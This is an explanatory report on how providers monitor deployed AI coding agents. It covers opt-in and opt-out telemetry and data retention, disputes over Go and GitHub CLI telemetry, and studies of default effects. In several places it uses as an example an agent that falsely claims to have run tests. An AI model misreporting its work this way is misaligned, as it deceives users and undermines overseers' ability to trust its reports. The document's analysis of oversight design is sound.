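# Opt-in and opt-out monitoring of deployed AI agents and coding tools

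## What AI providers can see of an agent's work, and who may refuse

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a browser or a code repository, that it uses to carry out a task over many steps. Coding agents are a common kind. A programmer describes a change in ordinary words, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Copilot from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

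The models behind these products normally run on the provider's servers, so the provider receives much of what the agent reads and does. It can search that data for misuse, meaning a person deliberately using an agent for harm such as fraud or a cyberattack. It can also search for misbehaviour, meaning an agent acting against what its user wants or has authorised, for instance by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. How much the provider may collect, keep and examine depends partly on whether monitoring is off until users accept it, on until they refuse it, or a condition of using the product. That choice affects how many people take part and how well they represent other users, and therefore what misuse and misbehaviour the provider can find.

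### What leaves the machine in one session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how OpenAI's Codex agent handles a user's request. In the example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Before sending the request, the Codex program on the user's computer adds general instructions for the model, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the folders it may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder and command shell. Even that note can reveal something about the user, since the folder path in Bolin's example includes his user name.

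The package and the request then go to the server. The model cannot open the README itself, so it replies with a command for Codex to run, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command locally, appends the output to the package and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another command. One turn can involve hundreds of such calls.

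By the end, the README's text has left the machine, although the user never pasted it anywhere. Each new request also includes the session's history so far. Codex could have OpenAI's server store the earlier part, but Bolin explains that it resends the history partly to support zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that represents it. A session's transcript is the full record of its prompts, outputs, tool calls and results.

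No privacy setting can switch this traffic off, because a model on a remote server cannot work without it. Settings govern what the provider does with the data afterwards. Users may also not realize everything they are sending. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay of January 2026, gives the example of someone who opens Claude Code in a Documents folder and asks for a note-taking app. The agent looks through the existing notes, including one with a medical record that the person had forgotten was there.

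Other data travels on separate channels. Anthropic's *Data usage*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes several:

- Telemetry, which is data that software sends to its maker about how it is used and how it performs. Claude Code reports response times, reliability and patterns of use, without code or file paths.
- Error reports, which go to Sentry, an outside error-logging service.
- The hostname of any site the agent is about to fetch, which Anthropic compares with a safety blocklist. The full address stays behind.
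- Feedback. When a user runs the `/feedback` command, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years.

Codex also sends usage metrics by default. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, these can show that the agent used its shell tool but do not include the command it ran. Services that a user connects to an agent also receive data, and OpenAI warns that those services' retention policies apply to it.

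Claude Code may also ask the user directly for a transcript. It occasionally asks how the session is going and records only a rating. It may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript to help improve Claude Code. "Yes" uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents started by the main one) and the raw session log from the user's disk. The software first removes known patterns of access keys and tokens but leaves in source code and file contents. Anthropic keeps the upload for up to six months and says it will not train models on it. "No" sends nothing, and "Don't ask again" stops the question in future sessions.

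A count of failed tool calls can reveal a bug, but finding out that an agent falsely claimed to have run tests requires the transcript, or at least a record of the commands and the claim.

### Three purposes under overlapping settings

Providers collect usage data to improve the product, train models, and detect misuse or misbehaviour. Product teams can learn a lot from crash reports and feature counts. Training requires many useful transcripts but can usually do without any particular one. Detection requires the particular session in which something went wrong, and a user who misused the agent has a reason to withhold that session.

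The settings do not fit these categories neatly. In 2025 Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* offered consumers one choice covering both model improvement and stronger safeguards against scams and abuse. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if a user refuses, the company may still analyse conversations flagged for safety review and may train its safeguards team's models on them.

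OpenAI's controls have different gaps. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a person who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up on a response, the entire conversation may be used for training. Codex also has a separate control for training on "full environments", which the main ChatGPT setting does not change. By contrast, when GitHub announced that it would train on Copilot data, it carried over the preference of everyone who had already refused collection for product improvement.

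Misbehaviour by an agent doesn't fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI says its abuse logs help it enforce its usage policies and mitigate harmful uses, which are both concerned with misuse by customers. An agent may mislead its own user without any customer breaking the rules, so a system built only to enforce customer rules could miss it.

### Opt-in, opt-out, active choice and required monitoring

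*Opt-in* data collection stays off until the user turns it on, as with Claude Code's transcript request, while *opt-out* collection runs until the user turns it off. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that, from April 24, 2026, data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans would be used for training unless the user opts out. Business and Enterprise plans are excluded. The data includes prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names, repository structure and how a user moves around a project.

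An *active choice* requires the user to pick yes or no before going on, with neither answer preselected. Anthropic's 2025 change partly fit this definition, because existing users who had not decided whether to allow training by October 8 had to make a selection to continue using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, nevertheless classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy permitted training unless users disabled the setting. The label also depends on how the screen presents the choice, since a compulsory pop-up with its switch already on is in effect an opt-out for anyone who clicks straight through.

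*Required monitoring* is collection that users can refuse only by not using the product. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs come close to this for ordinary customers of its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. OpenAI generates the logs by default for all API features. They may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Customers can apply to have their content excluded, but OpenAI must approve the request, so the monitoring is compulsory for those without approval.

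One developer can be subject to several of these arrangements, so saying that someone has "opted out" means little unless it is clear which use of which data they refused. A developer with a Claude Pro subscription has telemetry on by default, must decide whether to allow training, and shares survey transcripts only after agreeing to. The training setting cannot prevent retention of a flagged session. If the same developer uses Copilot Pro, training is on unless they have refused it.

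The table shows the main defaults. The Claude Code columns are based on Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026. The Codex columns are based on OpenAI's help and developer pages from autumn 2026, except that the metrics setting comes from a configuration guide from earlier that year and the consumer storage period comes from the January essay.

| | Claude Code: consumer | Claude Code: business | Codex: ChatGPT Plus and Pro | Codex: business and API |
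|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metrics | On; user can turn off | On when bought directly; usually off through cloud resellers | On; user can turn off | On; a configuration setting turns them off |
| Model training | User must choose | Off; organisation can opt in | On; user can turn off | Off; eligible API organisations can opt in |
| Standard storage of prompts and outputs | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training | 30 days; ZDR for approved organisations | 30 days with training off, according to *The Coding Agent Data Deal* | For the API, abuse logs for up to 30 days; exclusion needs approval |

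### Screening a request and keeping it

A provider can check a request while the model is answering it, or store the text and review it later. Live checks use a safety classifier, an automated system that scores prompts, outputs or whole sessions for signs of misuse or misbehaviour, and they don't require the provider to keep the text. Storing the text after the request has been answered is called retention, and it lets a classifier or a human reviewer examine the session days later.

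Zero data retention (ZDR) restricts what a provider stores but does not rule out screening. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that Claude Code prompts and responses under ZDR are processed in real time and are not stored after the response is returned, except to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Because Codex resends its history with each request, a classifier screening only the latest request could examine the session up to that point, at least until Codex shortens the history. Without stored data, though, the classifier cannot compare the session with the same customer's earlier ones, and an investigator who learns of a new kind of attack cannot search past sessions for it.

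ZDR also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if the session is flagged for a policy violation. OpenAI scans submitted images and files for child sexual abuse material and retains suspect images for manual review, even for customers with ZDR. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, while OpenAI offers some customers automated safety checks that work with storage the customer controls.

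According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company can keep flagged chats from consumer accounts for up to two years and the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven. A score that marks a chat as suspicious can therefore remain after the text needed to check it has been deleted.

Users have had less control over stored agent sessions than over stored chats. In January 2026, *The Coding Agent Data Deal* found no major coding agent that let consumers delete an individual transcript from the provider's servers. Consumers could delete their whole account, or turn off training and wait for the retention period to end. By May, Anthropic had documented a way to delete individual sessions of Claude Code on the web, the version that runs on Anthropic's own machines. For local sessions, Claude Code also stores a plain-text copy on the user's computer, for 30 days by default.

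### Who holds the choice

A developer on a personal plan makes these choices, but in a company an administrator usually does. OpenAI lets API organisations share data for training from individual projects or the whole organisation, and Anthropic enables ZDR one organisation at a time. The employer may also be watching. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, the Compliance API, which provides usage records to workspace customers, includes Codex activity from programs on employees' own machines.

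An employee can accidentally bypass a company's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement by signing in to Claude Code with a personal account or another organisation's key, so Anthropic provides managed settings that restrict which login developers may use. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* addresses the same problem by approving Copilot for university code only under university-managed licences. It allows a personal plan only with training disabled and prior written approval.

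Claude Code's defaults also change when a company buys model access through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Metrics and error reports are normally off, but quality surveys and the hostname check stay on. Anthropic documents a variable that the platform hosting Claude Code can set to turn metrics on by default.

The reseller also does its own monitoring. Under its *Abuse monitoring* policy, Google Cloud may store prompts for up to 90 days but does not use them for training, and customers may ask to opt out. An opt-out may not be available for models that Google Cloud designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's. Under a 2025 version of the policy, Google Cloud did not log prompts for abuse monitoring if the customer had an invoiced billing account. In other cases, the model maker decides instead of the reseller. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some model makers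 require Amazon to carry out human review as a condition of access to their models.

Many of the people affected have no setting to change. The medical record in the Documents folder could describe a relative or a patient rather than the user. Anthropic's *Model training notice* acknowledges that its services may incidentally process the personal data of people who are not users. It describes rights to object or request deletion, which vary by country, but cautions that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex. When a business customer puts personal data into a prompt, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* makes that customer the "controller", the party that decides how to use the data. A person named in the file would then have to contact that business, which they may not know uses an agent.

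Similarly, when two individuals share a private GitHub repository, one author's opt-out does not cover the other's Copilot sessions, even when both are working on the same file. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", but it may train on code that Copilot processes while someone is working in one, unless that user has opted out. Enterprise-owned repositories are exempt.

Possible victims of misuse have no say either, and their interests often conflict with those of people whose data appears in transcripts. Someone whose medical record has ended up in a transcript would generally want the provider to delete it quickly, while someone defrauded with an agent's help may need the provider to have kept the transcript long enough to identify the account responsible.

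## Disputes over usage reporting in developer tools: Go, GitHub CLI and others

Makers of developer tools argued about these defaults before coding agents became common, usually over data far less revealing than a transcript. The best-documented dispute concerns Go, an open-source programming language that Google started and largely funds. In February 2023 Russ Cox, who then led the project, proposed usage reporting that would run unless users turned it off. Sixteen days later he made it opt-in. The Go team has since published much of the data it received, which shows the consequences of that choice.

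### A bug that nobody reported

Without telemetry, developers learn about problems from bug reports and surveys. *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (Cox, 2023) describes a fault that neither revealed. In early 2020 the Go team changed how it built the macOS version of Go 1.14. The change made the precompiled standard library look out of date, so Go recompiled it on first use. For programs that used the network package, recompiling required Xcode, Apple's developer toolkit. Mac users without Xcode saw a pop-up explaining how to install it and accepted that Go needed it. Nobody reported the fault, and the team found it in late 2022 while investigating something else.

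The team's automated tests missed the bug because they ran in the same modified environment as the build. A count of how often Go failed to find a usable precompiled package would have shown a 100% failure rate on every Mac running Go 1.14 or later.

Surveys work poorly for rarely used features, because the questions waste most respondents' time and it takes many answers to measure a small number of users. The Go team once drafted an announcement that it would remove a build option it believed was broken, then heard from a few people who were using it. In 2023, the team still did not know how many others used it.

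### How the proposed system worked

Cox (2023), in *The Design of Transparent Telemetry*, sets out the original version in five steps:

1. *Count locally.* Go's tools add to named counters in a file on the user's computer and start a new file each week. To track how often builds miss the cache, for example, eleven counters record how many builds fell into each band between 0% and 100%. The file holds totals, with no log of events in order. Some counters also record which functions inside Go's own tools were running at the time.
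2. *Approve each metric in public.* A developer proposes a specific graph with a margin of error. If reviewers approve it, the server works out which counters it needs and how many systems must report them. The list cannot contain wildcards, so nobody can request every counter that begins with `import:` and sweep up the name of a company's private package.
3. *Choose systems at random.* Once a week a program on each computer draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.1 or more, the program stops without contacting the server. Otherwise it downloads the list and reports the counters whose sampling rate is at least as high as the number it drew. A draw of 0.05 triggers a counter with a rate of 0.1 but not one with a rate of 0.01.
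4. *Publish everything.* The server posts the graphs and the raw reports, so the Go team sees nothing that the public cannot. Reports contain no user or machine ID, and nothing links one week's report to the next. The server necessarily sees the sender's IP address but does not store it with the report.
5. *Let users refuse.* One command turns the system off. The program sends nothing during the first week after installation, and it does not notify the server when someone opts out.

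These protections reduce the data the team collects. Because of the one-week wait, temporary machines that exist only to run a build would never report anything.

### Why Cox chose opt-out, then opt-in

Cox argued that most people never change a default, so an opt-in system would collect data mainly from power users. He also thought that developers too often treat an opt-in checkbox as permission to collect more than they need. He had to keep the data minimal because he wanted a system that could reasonably be on by default.

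In the 2023 thread *Go and telemetry* on the Go developers' mailing list, he conceded that users gain little directly from taking part. Most of the benefit goes to other people, whose systems can report less often and whose usage patterns show up more clearly. One refusal hardly matters, but if 99% of systems send no reports, the team makes mistakes that hurt everyone. He judged the default by whether the vast majority of users would agree with it after a half-hour explanation.

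The public discussion, *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, reached 506 comments before Cox locked it two days later. Some commenters objected to any default collection, however small, saying that what they did on their own computers was not the Go team's business. Others distrusted Google. More careful critics accepted the design and the current team's good faith, but pointed out that once the channel existed, a later team could change what the tools send.

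Cox answered this last point in *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023), arguing that anyone who wanted to add invasive reporting would have to change the source code and release a new version, whether or not harmless reporting was already there. Since Go is open source, outsiders can watch for such changes. This answers the fear of secret changes well, but it does less for users who do not want to keep checking.

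One professional user also warned on the mailing list that compliance staff want proof that data cannot leave the company, and a setting that an employee might forget to change does not give them that. Another participant proposed that the `go` command keep warning users until they explicitly set telemetry to on or off. Commenters on GitHub suggested reminders and consent that expires on a fixed date.

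On February 24 Cox announced the switch. Several people had told him they would opt in to the system but would turn it off if it were on by default. A few had warned that if a company was publicly known as the only user of some obscure configuration, someone might identify its reports and learn which other features it used. Cox could not think of a way to exploit that but didn't want to dismiss it. He also worried that other projects might cite Go to justify opt-out systems that were less careful about what they collected.

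Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography specialist who had supported the original plan, replied in the thread that critics had shouted the team into a "dramatically less useful and marginally more invasive design". He asked how the team could now answer people who wondered why such a safe system was off by default. Cox responded on March 6 that the shouting had not really influenced the decision, and that quiet comments and private emails from long-time contributors had mattered far more. He told Valsorda that individual users should decide whether to take part in any data collection, even if the system is perfectly safe.

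That reason differs from the ones he gave in February. Better engineering could reduce the risk of re-identification, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the decision belongs to the user.

The participants in the debate were not a representative sample of developers. Valsorda reported that the people he approached privately were positive or lukewarm, while most of those who objected on social media were attacking a design that nobody had proposed. Another contributor, Josh Bleecher Snyder, suggested choosing participants in such discussions at random.

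### Fewer participants, more reports from each

Cox's system needs about 16,000 reports a week to measure something to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. The standard formula for a yes-or-no question gives nearly the same figure:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e² = 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 16,600

Here z is the value for 99% confidence, e is the margin of error, and p is the share of systems with the feature, set at one half because that value requires the largest sample. The total number of systems does not appear in the formula, so a random sample of 16,000 is about as accurate for a billion systems as for a million.

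Each participant's weekly chance of reporting is therefore 16,000 divided by the number of participants. Cox works this out for a million and 100,000 participants, and the other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

| Systems taking part | Chance of reporting in a given week | Reports per system per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 16% | 8 |
| 30,000 | 53% | 28 |
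| 16,000 | 100% | 52 |

Cox thought a million participating installations was plausible under opt-out and said he would be happy with 100,000 under opt-in. On those figures, each installation would send a report about every six weeks under opt-in, compared with less than once a year under opt-out. He concluded that opt-in is "fundamentally more invasive" for any given installation.

This is correct for each participant, but the total is 16,000 reports a week either way. Under opt-out, the reports come from a million systems, so each system rarely sends one, but many of their owners have never thought about the setting. Under opt-in, fewer people send reports more often, and all of them have agreed to it. Someone who cares most about how much data is taken from any one person should therefore prefer opt-out, while opt-in suits someone more concerned about data being taken without agreement.

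Opt-in also has what Cox called a campaign cost, because the team has to keep asking users to opt in. He planned to ask in blog posts, surveys and code editors, and during installation, where users would choose between two buttons with neither preselected. He hoped 10% of users would accept and said he would be thrilled with 20%, though he had heard that typical rates could be as low as a few percent.

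Even 1% of an estimated three million installations, or 30,000, would be enough for accurate figures if opting in were uncorrelated with what the team wanted to measure, but Cox expected a correlation. The campaign itself would favour people who read the Go blog, answered surveys or used the editor that displayed the request, and could miss people who installed Go through a package manager.

### What opt-in produced

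The Go team accepted the revised proposal in April 2023. Reporting first shipped that October in gopls, a background program that gives code editors features such as completion and cross-references for Go. According to The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*, published in September 2024, around 100 users turned reporting on after the launch. The team received almost no data from Windows.

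To reach more people, the team added a prompt to the Go extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. By the time of the post, the prompt had gone to 5% of the extension's users, and participation had grown to about 1,800 a week. The prompt also skewed the sample noticeably towards VS Code users, compared with the latest Go survey. The team planned to correct this by prompting users of other editors too.

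The sampling formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 99% confidence for a random sample of 1,800, and about 13 for one of 100, so this was far from the target. The real margins were worse because neither group was random. If everyone else with the extension had accepted at the same rate, a full rollout would have produced more than 16,000 acceptances. But the team had also prompted every user of the extension's nightly test version, which probably inflated the early numbers.

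According to Go's telemetry documentation, systems will start randomly skipping uploads only once enough users opt in. Until then, a participant can expect to upload about once a week, roughly sixty times as often as under the opt-out plan with a million systems.

The reports were useful all the same. The gopls developers had marked conditions in their code that they believed could never occur, and a counter recorded whenever one did. They had seldom seen this happen in tests or in their own work. Once random VS Code users started sending reports, many of these conditions turned up, often with enough detail for the developers to reproduce and fix long-standing bugs. Some of the bugs affected users directly, for instance by causing missing cross-references or slightly wrong completions. Users might assume these annoyances were intended, or be unable to reproduce them for a bug report.

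A crash counter found two more bugs when only a handful of participants had software new enough to run it. A single report from an affected machine can reveal a bug, so a small, unrepresentative group is enough to find one, but estimating how many users have it requires a representative sample.

The same difference limits what can be concluded from reports that show no problems. Cox wrote that if 10,000 visible systems all work properly, a problem affecting even 5% of all systems is incredibly unlikely. That is true of a random sample, but a serious fault confined to Windows could have affected many gopls users without appearing in the early data at all.

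The system was still running in late 2026, and Go's public telemetry site had charts for November 5 to 11 covering the compiler, the `go` command, gopls, a debugger and a vulnerability scanner. The charts included counts for gopls's MCP server, the interface through which AI agents can call it. Go's May 2026 release notes for gopls v0.22.0 also suggest that the system was useful. According to the notes, crashes had become so rare that a significant and growing share of the telemetry reports clearly came from failing hardware.

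Opt-in programmes have to keep recruiting. According to Go's documentation, people who replace their computers have to opt in again, and a group recruited through a blog post may be skewed towards experienced developers from the start and become more so over time.

*Microsoft build of Go Telemetry* (Adams, 2025) announced that Microsoft's own build of Go would report usage data from version 1.25 unless developers opted out. According to DevClass' *Things Go better with telemetry*, developers have mainly used this build to meet a US cryptography standard required in some government and financial work. Microsoft's reporting can run alongside Go's official opt-in system, so a developer who has refused the official telemetry may still be sending data to Microsoft unless they have also set a separate variable.

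### GitHub CLI

GitHub CLI (`gh`) lets developers manage repositories, issues and code changes from a terminal. AI agents increasingly run it too, which GitHub gave as a reason for wanting usage data. GitHub turned on telemetry by default in April 2026, with version 2.91.0.

The data is pseudonymous, with an ID in place of the user's name. GitHub's *Telemetry* gives a sample record for a command that lists a user's archived repositories. `gh` sends the command, the name of the option used, the time, the operating system, the processor type and the `gh` version. The record also has a field for the agent running the command and IDs for that run and the device. A later example from GitHub adds whether the command ran in an automated build. When a user installs a skill (a set of instructions for an agent) from a public repository, `gh` also sends the skill's name and source.

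`gh` collects much less than a Copilot transcript contains, but more than Go does. Go uploads weekly totals with no ID, while `gh` produces timestamped records of individual commands. GitHub's two samples have timestamps eight days apart and the same device ID, so GitHub can apparently link one machine's commands over time. The data goes to GitHub's internal analytics system, whereas the Go team publishes its reports.

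GitHub explained that `gh` users can inspect the telemetry with a logging mode, which prints a command's record instead of sending it, and can opt out with either of two environment variables or a configuration setting. Opting out does not cover extensions, which may collect their own data, or Copilot CLI, which has separate arrangements. `gh` collects no telemetry when it connects to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies host themselves.

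Critics objected as much to how GitHub announced the telemetry as to the data it collected. According to Masiero's *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection*, GitHub first mentioned the change only in release notes and documentation, and then published a blog post. Techzine relayed criticism from The Register that GitHub had not announced the change widely or fully documented every data point it might collect. GitHub's users learned of the telemetry when it shipped, whereas Cox had argued publicly for more than two weeks about Go's system before it existed.

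Some Linux distributions then reversed the default for their own users, since the volunteer maintainers who repackage software for them can change its settings. Masiero reported that Arch Linux disabled the telemetry starting with package version 2.91.0-3. Gentoo removed it with a patch. In nixpkgs, the software collection for the NixOS distribution, a change by Benedikt Ritter sets the opt-out variable every time `gh` starts. Environment variables override the tool's own configuration, so nixpkgs users who want to send data have to modify the package.

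Usage reporting is thus opt-out for developers who download the program from GitHub and opt-in for those who get it from nixpkgs, where turning it on takes some effort. GitHub's data will undercount people who install the program from distributions that turned reporting off.

GitHub has kept telemetry on by default. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes*, which collects releases up to October 26, 2026, lists several changes to telemetry but no move to opt-in. In September GitHub began counting attached files. The same release disabled telemetry for some unauthenticated requests to Enterprise Server, which suggests the promised exemption had not covered every case. In October GitHub added events for signing in and renewing credentials.

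### Other tools, other outcomes

In October 2019, GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, planned to add close to mandatory usage tracking to its website and its paid self-hosted product. Users would have had to accept new terms to continue. Customers objected to the requirement and to the involvement of an outside analytics company, and GitLab withdrew the plan within days.

Users sometimes object even to opt-in telemetry. In May 2021 the new owner of Audacity, an audio editor, proposed telemetry that would stay off until users accepted it. Many users rejected the idea solely because the data would go through analytics services run by Google and the Russian company Yandex. The owner dropped the proposal that month.

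Microsoft's .NET development tools have kept their opt-out telemetry for years. Cox complained that the tools could report full file paths, and that the documentation told developers to avoid building software in folders with revealing names. He argued that users should never be responsible for keeping private data out of a telemetry system. He was also frustrated that many people in the Go debate treated his much narrower design as equivalent to Microsoft's.

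Opt-out reporting does not necessarily drive users away. Cox observed that people seemed generally to accept it in Homebrew, a package manager, and that 74% of developers in a 2022 survey used VS Code despite its detailed telemetry. This does not show that users had agreed to the reporting, since some may not have known about it and others may have tolerated it because they found the tool useful.

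A dispute over devenv, a tool for setting up development environments, raised the question of who chooses a tool's telemetry default. Packagers at nixpkgs had disabled devenv's telemetry by default. Domen Kožar, who wrote devenv and also maintained the package, reversed their change. He objected that nobody had asked him and that the tool's generation feature would be very hard to improve without the data.

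In the forum thread *Should commercial actors ship telemetry in nixpkgs?*, one participant answered that he had a conflict of interest and that users' wishes should come first. Participants had been debating the opt-out setting when another read the code and concluded that the feature bundled up the source code in a user's repository and uploaded it. As that person read it, opting out did not stop this upload, the most sensitive transfer, and only attached a note asking the server not to use it as telemetry. The person responsible apologised and agreed that the whole source should not be uploaded.

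### What carries over to safety monitoring

Misbehaviour by agents can go unnoticed, much as the gopls bugs did. A programmer may never notice that an agent has falsely reported that the tests passed, just as gopls users did not notice a missing cross-reference or thought it was normal. A few thousand volunteers could be enough to reveal such a fault if it is fairly common and occurs in the kind of work they do.

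Collecting the evidence is harder, however. The gopls developers knew in advance which conditions to count and could report each one without including the user's code. An agent's false claim about tests appears only in the session record. A provider could check the claim against the commands on the user's computer and upload only a count, but it would have no transcript to examine if the count rose.

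Go's method for choosing a sample size works poorly for detecting rare misuse. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is part of a cyberattack. A random sample of 16,000 sessions would have about a 15% chance of including even one such session, though it could measure the popularity of a common feature precisely.

Opt-out has a privacy advantage in Cox's system because the team needs a fixed number of reports, so each additional participant reduces how much the others have to send. This advantage is lost when a provider is looking for attacks, since it has to check each new participant's sessions without checking the others' any less.

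A provider that wants to catch misuse can't simply copy the features that made Go's telemetry relatively easy to defend, because several of them would hinder investigations. Investigators couldn't use reports without an ID to find the account behind an attack. A week's delay in reporting may be too long to stop the attack, and a public list of every signal would help attackers avoid detection.

Users also have less power to check or change monitoring that runs on a model provider's servers. Arch and nixpkgs could switch off `gh` telemetry because the reporting code runs on the user's machine. Packagers cannot patch a model provider's abuse logging, and outsiders cannot inspect it as they can inspect Go's source code. This makes it harder to address the worry that a company will later expand its collection.

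Cox's final reason for opt-in, that participation should be up to the individual, is also easier to accept for product telemetry than for monitoring meant to catch misuse. A Go user who refuses telemetry makes the data slightly less accurate and may delay a bug fix for other users, but if someone planning fraud refuses monitoring, much of the harm falls on the intended victim.

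## How much a default changes who takes part

The default effect is the difference in participation caused only by which option applies when a person does nothing. Researchers measure it by asking similar groups the same question and changing only which answer is recorded for people who don't respond. Most of the evidence comes from organ donation, pensions, medical research and marketing. The results vary too widely to apply a single figure to coding tools, but the reasons they vary are informative.

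### Organ donors, pension savers and exam candidates

The best-known example is a 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Those given a default could change it with one click. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default.

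Johnson and Goldstein also compared rates of consent to organ donation across European countries. The rates ranged from 86% to 99% in countries with an opt-out system and from 4% to 28% in those with an opt-in system, as Kalkstein, De Lima and colleagues recount in *Defaults are not a panacea* (2022). The opt-out figures count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. Actual donation rates were only 1.16 to 1.56 times higher under opt-out, partly because hospitals may turn down diseased organs or respect a family's objections. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of these policies, treats an opt-out system as one factor among many and recommends spending on the hospital systems that make transplants possible.

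Pension defaults have a more direct effect. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that had started automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace retirement account. Participation among new hires rose from 37% to 86%. According to Choi, Laibson and colleagues, participation across the whole workforce rose by only 11 percentage points in the first fifteen months, because existing employees still had to opt in. A software company that changes a default only for new accounts will probably see a similar delay.

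Berk, Choi and colleagues found an effect of the same size for short-term savings accounts funded from employees' pay. In one experiment, participation was 48 percentage points higher under automatic enrolment after nine months. In another, covering 3,605 people, an employer switched new hires to opt-out after years of opt-in. Eighteen months into the job, participation was again 48 points higher among those hired under opt-out than among those hired under opt-in.

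The effect was about half as large when Germany began automatically enrolling low-income employees nationwide in its public pension system. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, estimate that this raised participation by 23 percentage points, even though most of the people enrolled opted out. The default had more influence where the incentive to save was larger, and among people who did not know whether they were enrolled.

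A default can also change how people answer without changing what they do later. Kalkstein and colleagues randomly assigned 32,508 American high-school students to two versions of a page about registering for Advanced Placement exams, which can earn college credit. One version preselected "Confirm registration", while the other offered two buttons with neither selected. More students registered when confirmation was preselected, but there was no significant difference in how many took the exam. In the months between registration and the exam, teachers and coordinators had checked the exam orders again, usually without any default, and students could also choose not to attend.

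Telemetry is more like pension enrollment, because once it is on, the software sends reports without anyone having to decide again. A setting that only lets a provider ask for transcripts is more like exam registration, because the user can refuse each request.

### A tick box and the word "not"

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) report the experiments that most closely resemble choosing a privacy setting. At the end of an online health survey, they asked 277 people whether they would accept invitations to further surveys. Each person saw one of four versions of a tick box.

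| Text beside the box | Box at the start | Agreed to further contact |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | Empty | 48.2% |
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | Ticked | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | Empty | 96.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | Ticked | 69.2% |

When people were shown an empty "Do NOT notify me" box, 96% left it empty and were signed up. Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because a pre-ticked "Notify me" box, which also signs up anyone who ignores it, did not produce the same 96%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a pre-ticked box alerts some people that they are making a decision.

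A second experiment, with 235 people, used "Yes" and "No" buttons instead of the box. With the positive wording, 59.9% agreed when "No" was preselected and 89.2% when "Yes" was. With neither preselected, 88.5% agreed, so an active choice produced nearly the same result as an opt-out. Education and years of internet use did not detectably change how strongly the default influenced people.

Johnson and colleagues warn that their result might not apply to other groups or to privacy more generally. The participants had already volunteered for a survey panel, and the question was whether they wanted more surveys, so their answers may not show that most people who fail to opt in elsewhere would agree if they had to answer.

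A much larger repeat of both studies weakened the case further. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 1,920 Americans recruited through an online work platform. The organ-donation effect shrank from 40 percentage points to 11, with 62.5% agreeing under opt-in and 73.5% under opt-out. They found no overall default effect for the survey invitations, where 61.1% agreed under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. They note that the 2002 experiment had only about 39 people in each condition, and that attitudes to online surveys may have changed.

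The wording, however, made a large difference. Of those asked the positive question, 91.7% agreed to be notified, compared with 28.9% of those who saw "Do NOT notify me". When Chandrashekar and colleagues offered information about organ donation instead, the gap reversed, with 24.9% accepting it under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative.

Both results are about what one would expect if many people had missed the word "not". Suppose that a share p of people want the messages and a share m misread the negative question. The apparent rate of agreement is then

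p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m.

With p taken from the positive question, m is about 75% for the surveys and 79% for the organ-donation information. This calculation is rough because it ignores the preselected buttons, but it would explain why the gap changed direction. It also calls for caution about settings with names like "disable telemetry", where "true" means no and "false" means yes, because some of the participation and some of the refusals that a provider records may be reading errors.

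### Recruiting patients by letter and telephone

Junghans, Feder and colleagues (2005), in *Recruiting patients to medical research*, compared opt-in and opt-out recruitment for a study in which patients had to attend a research clinic, not just leave a default unchanged. They invited 510 patients with angina from two general practices in and near London, and randomly assigned each to one of the two approaches.

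Patients in the opt-in group had to phone or return a card if they were interested, and those who did neither received only one reminder letter. Patients in the opt-out group learned that a researcher would contact them in two weeks unless they declined, and the researchers then phoned everyone who had not declined. Clinic attendance was 38% in the opt-in group and 50% in the opt-out group. The patients who attended also differed in health between the two groups.

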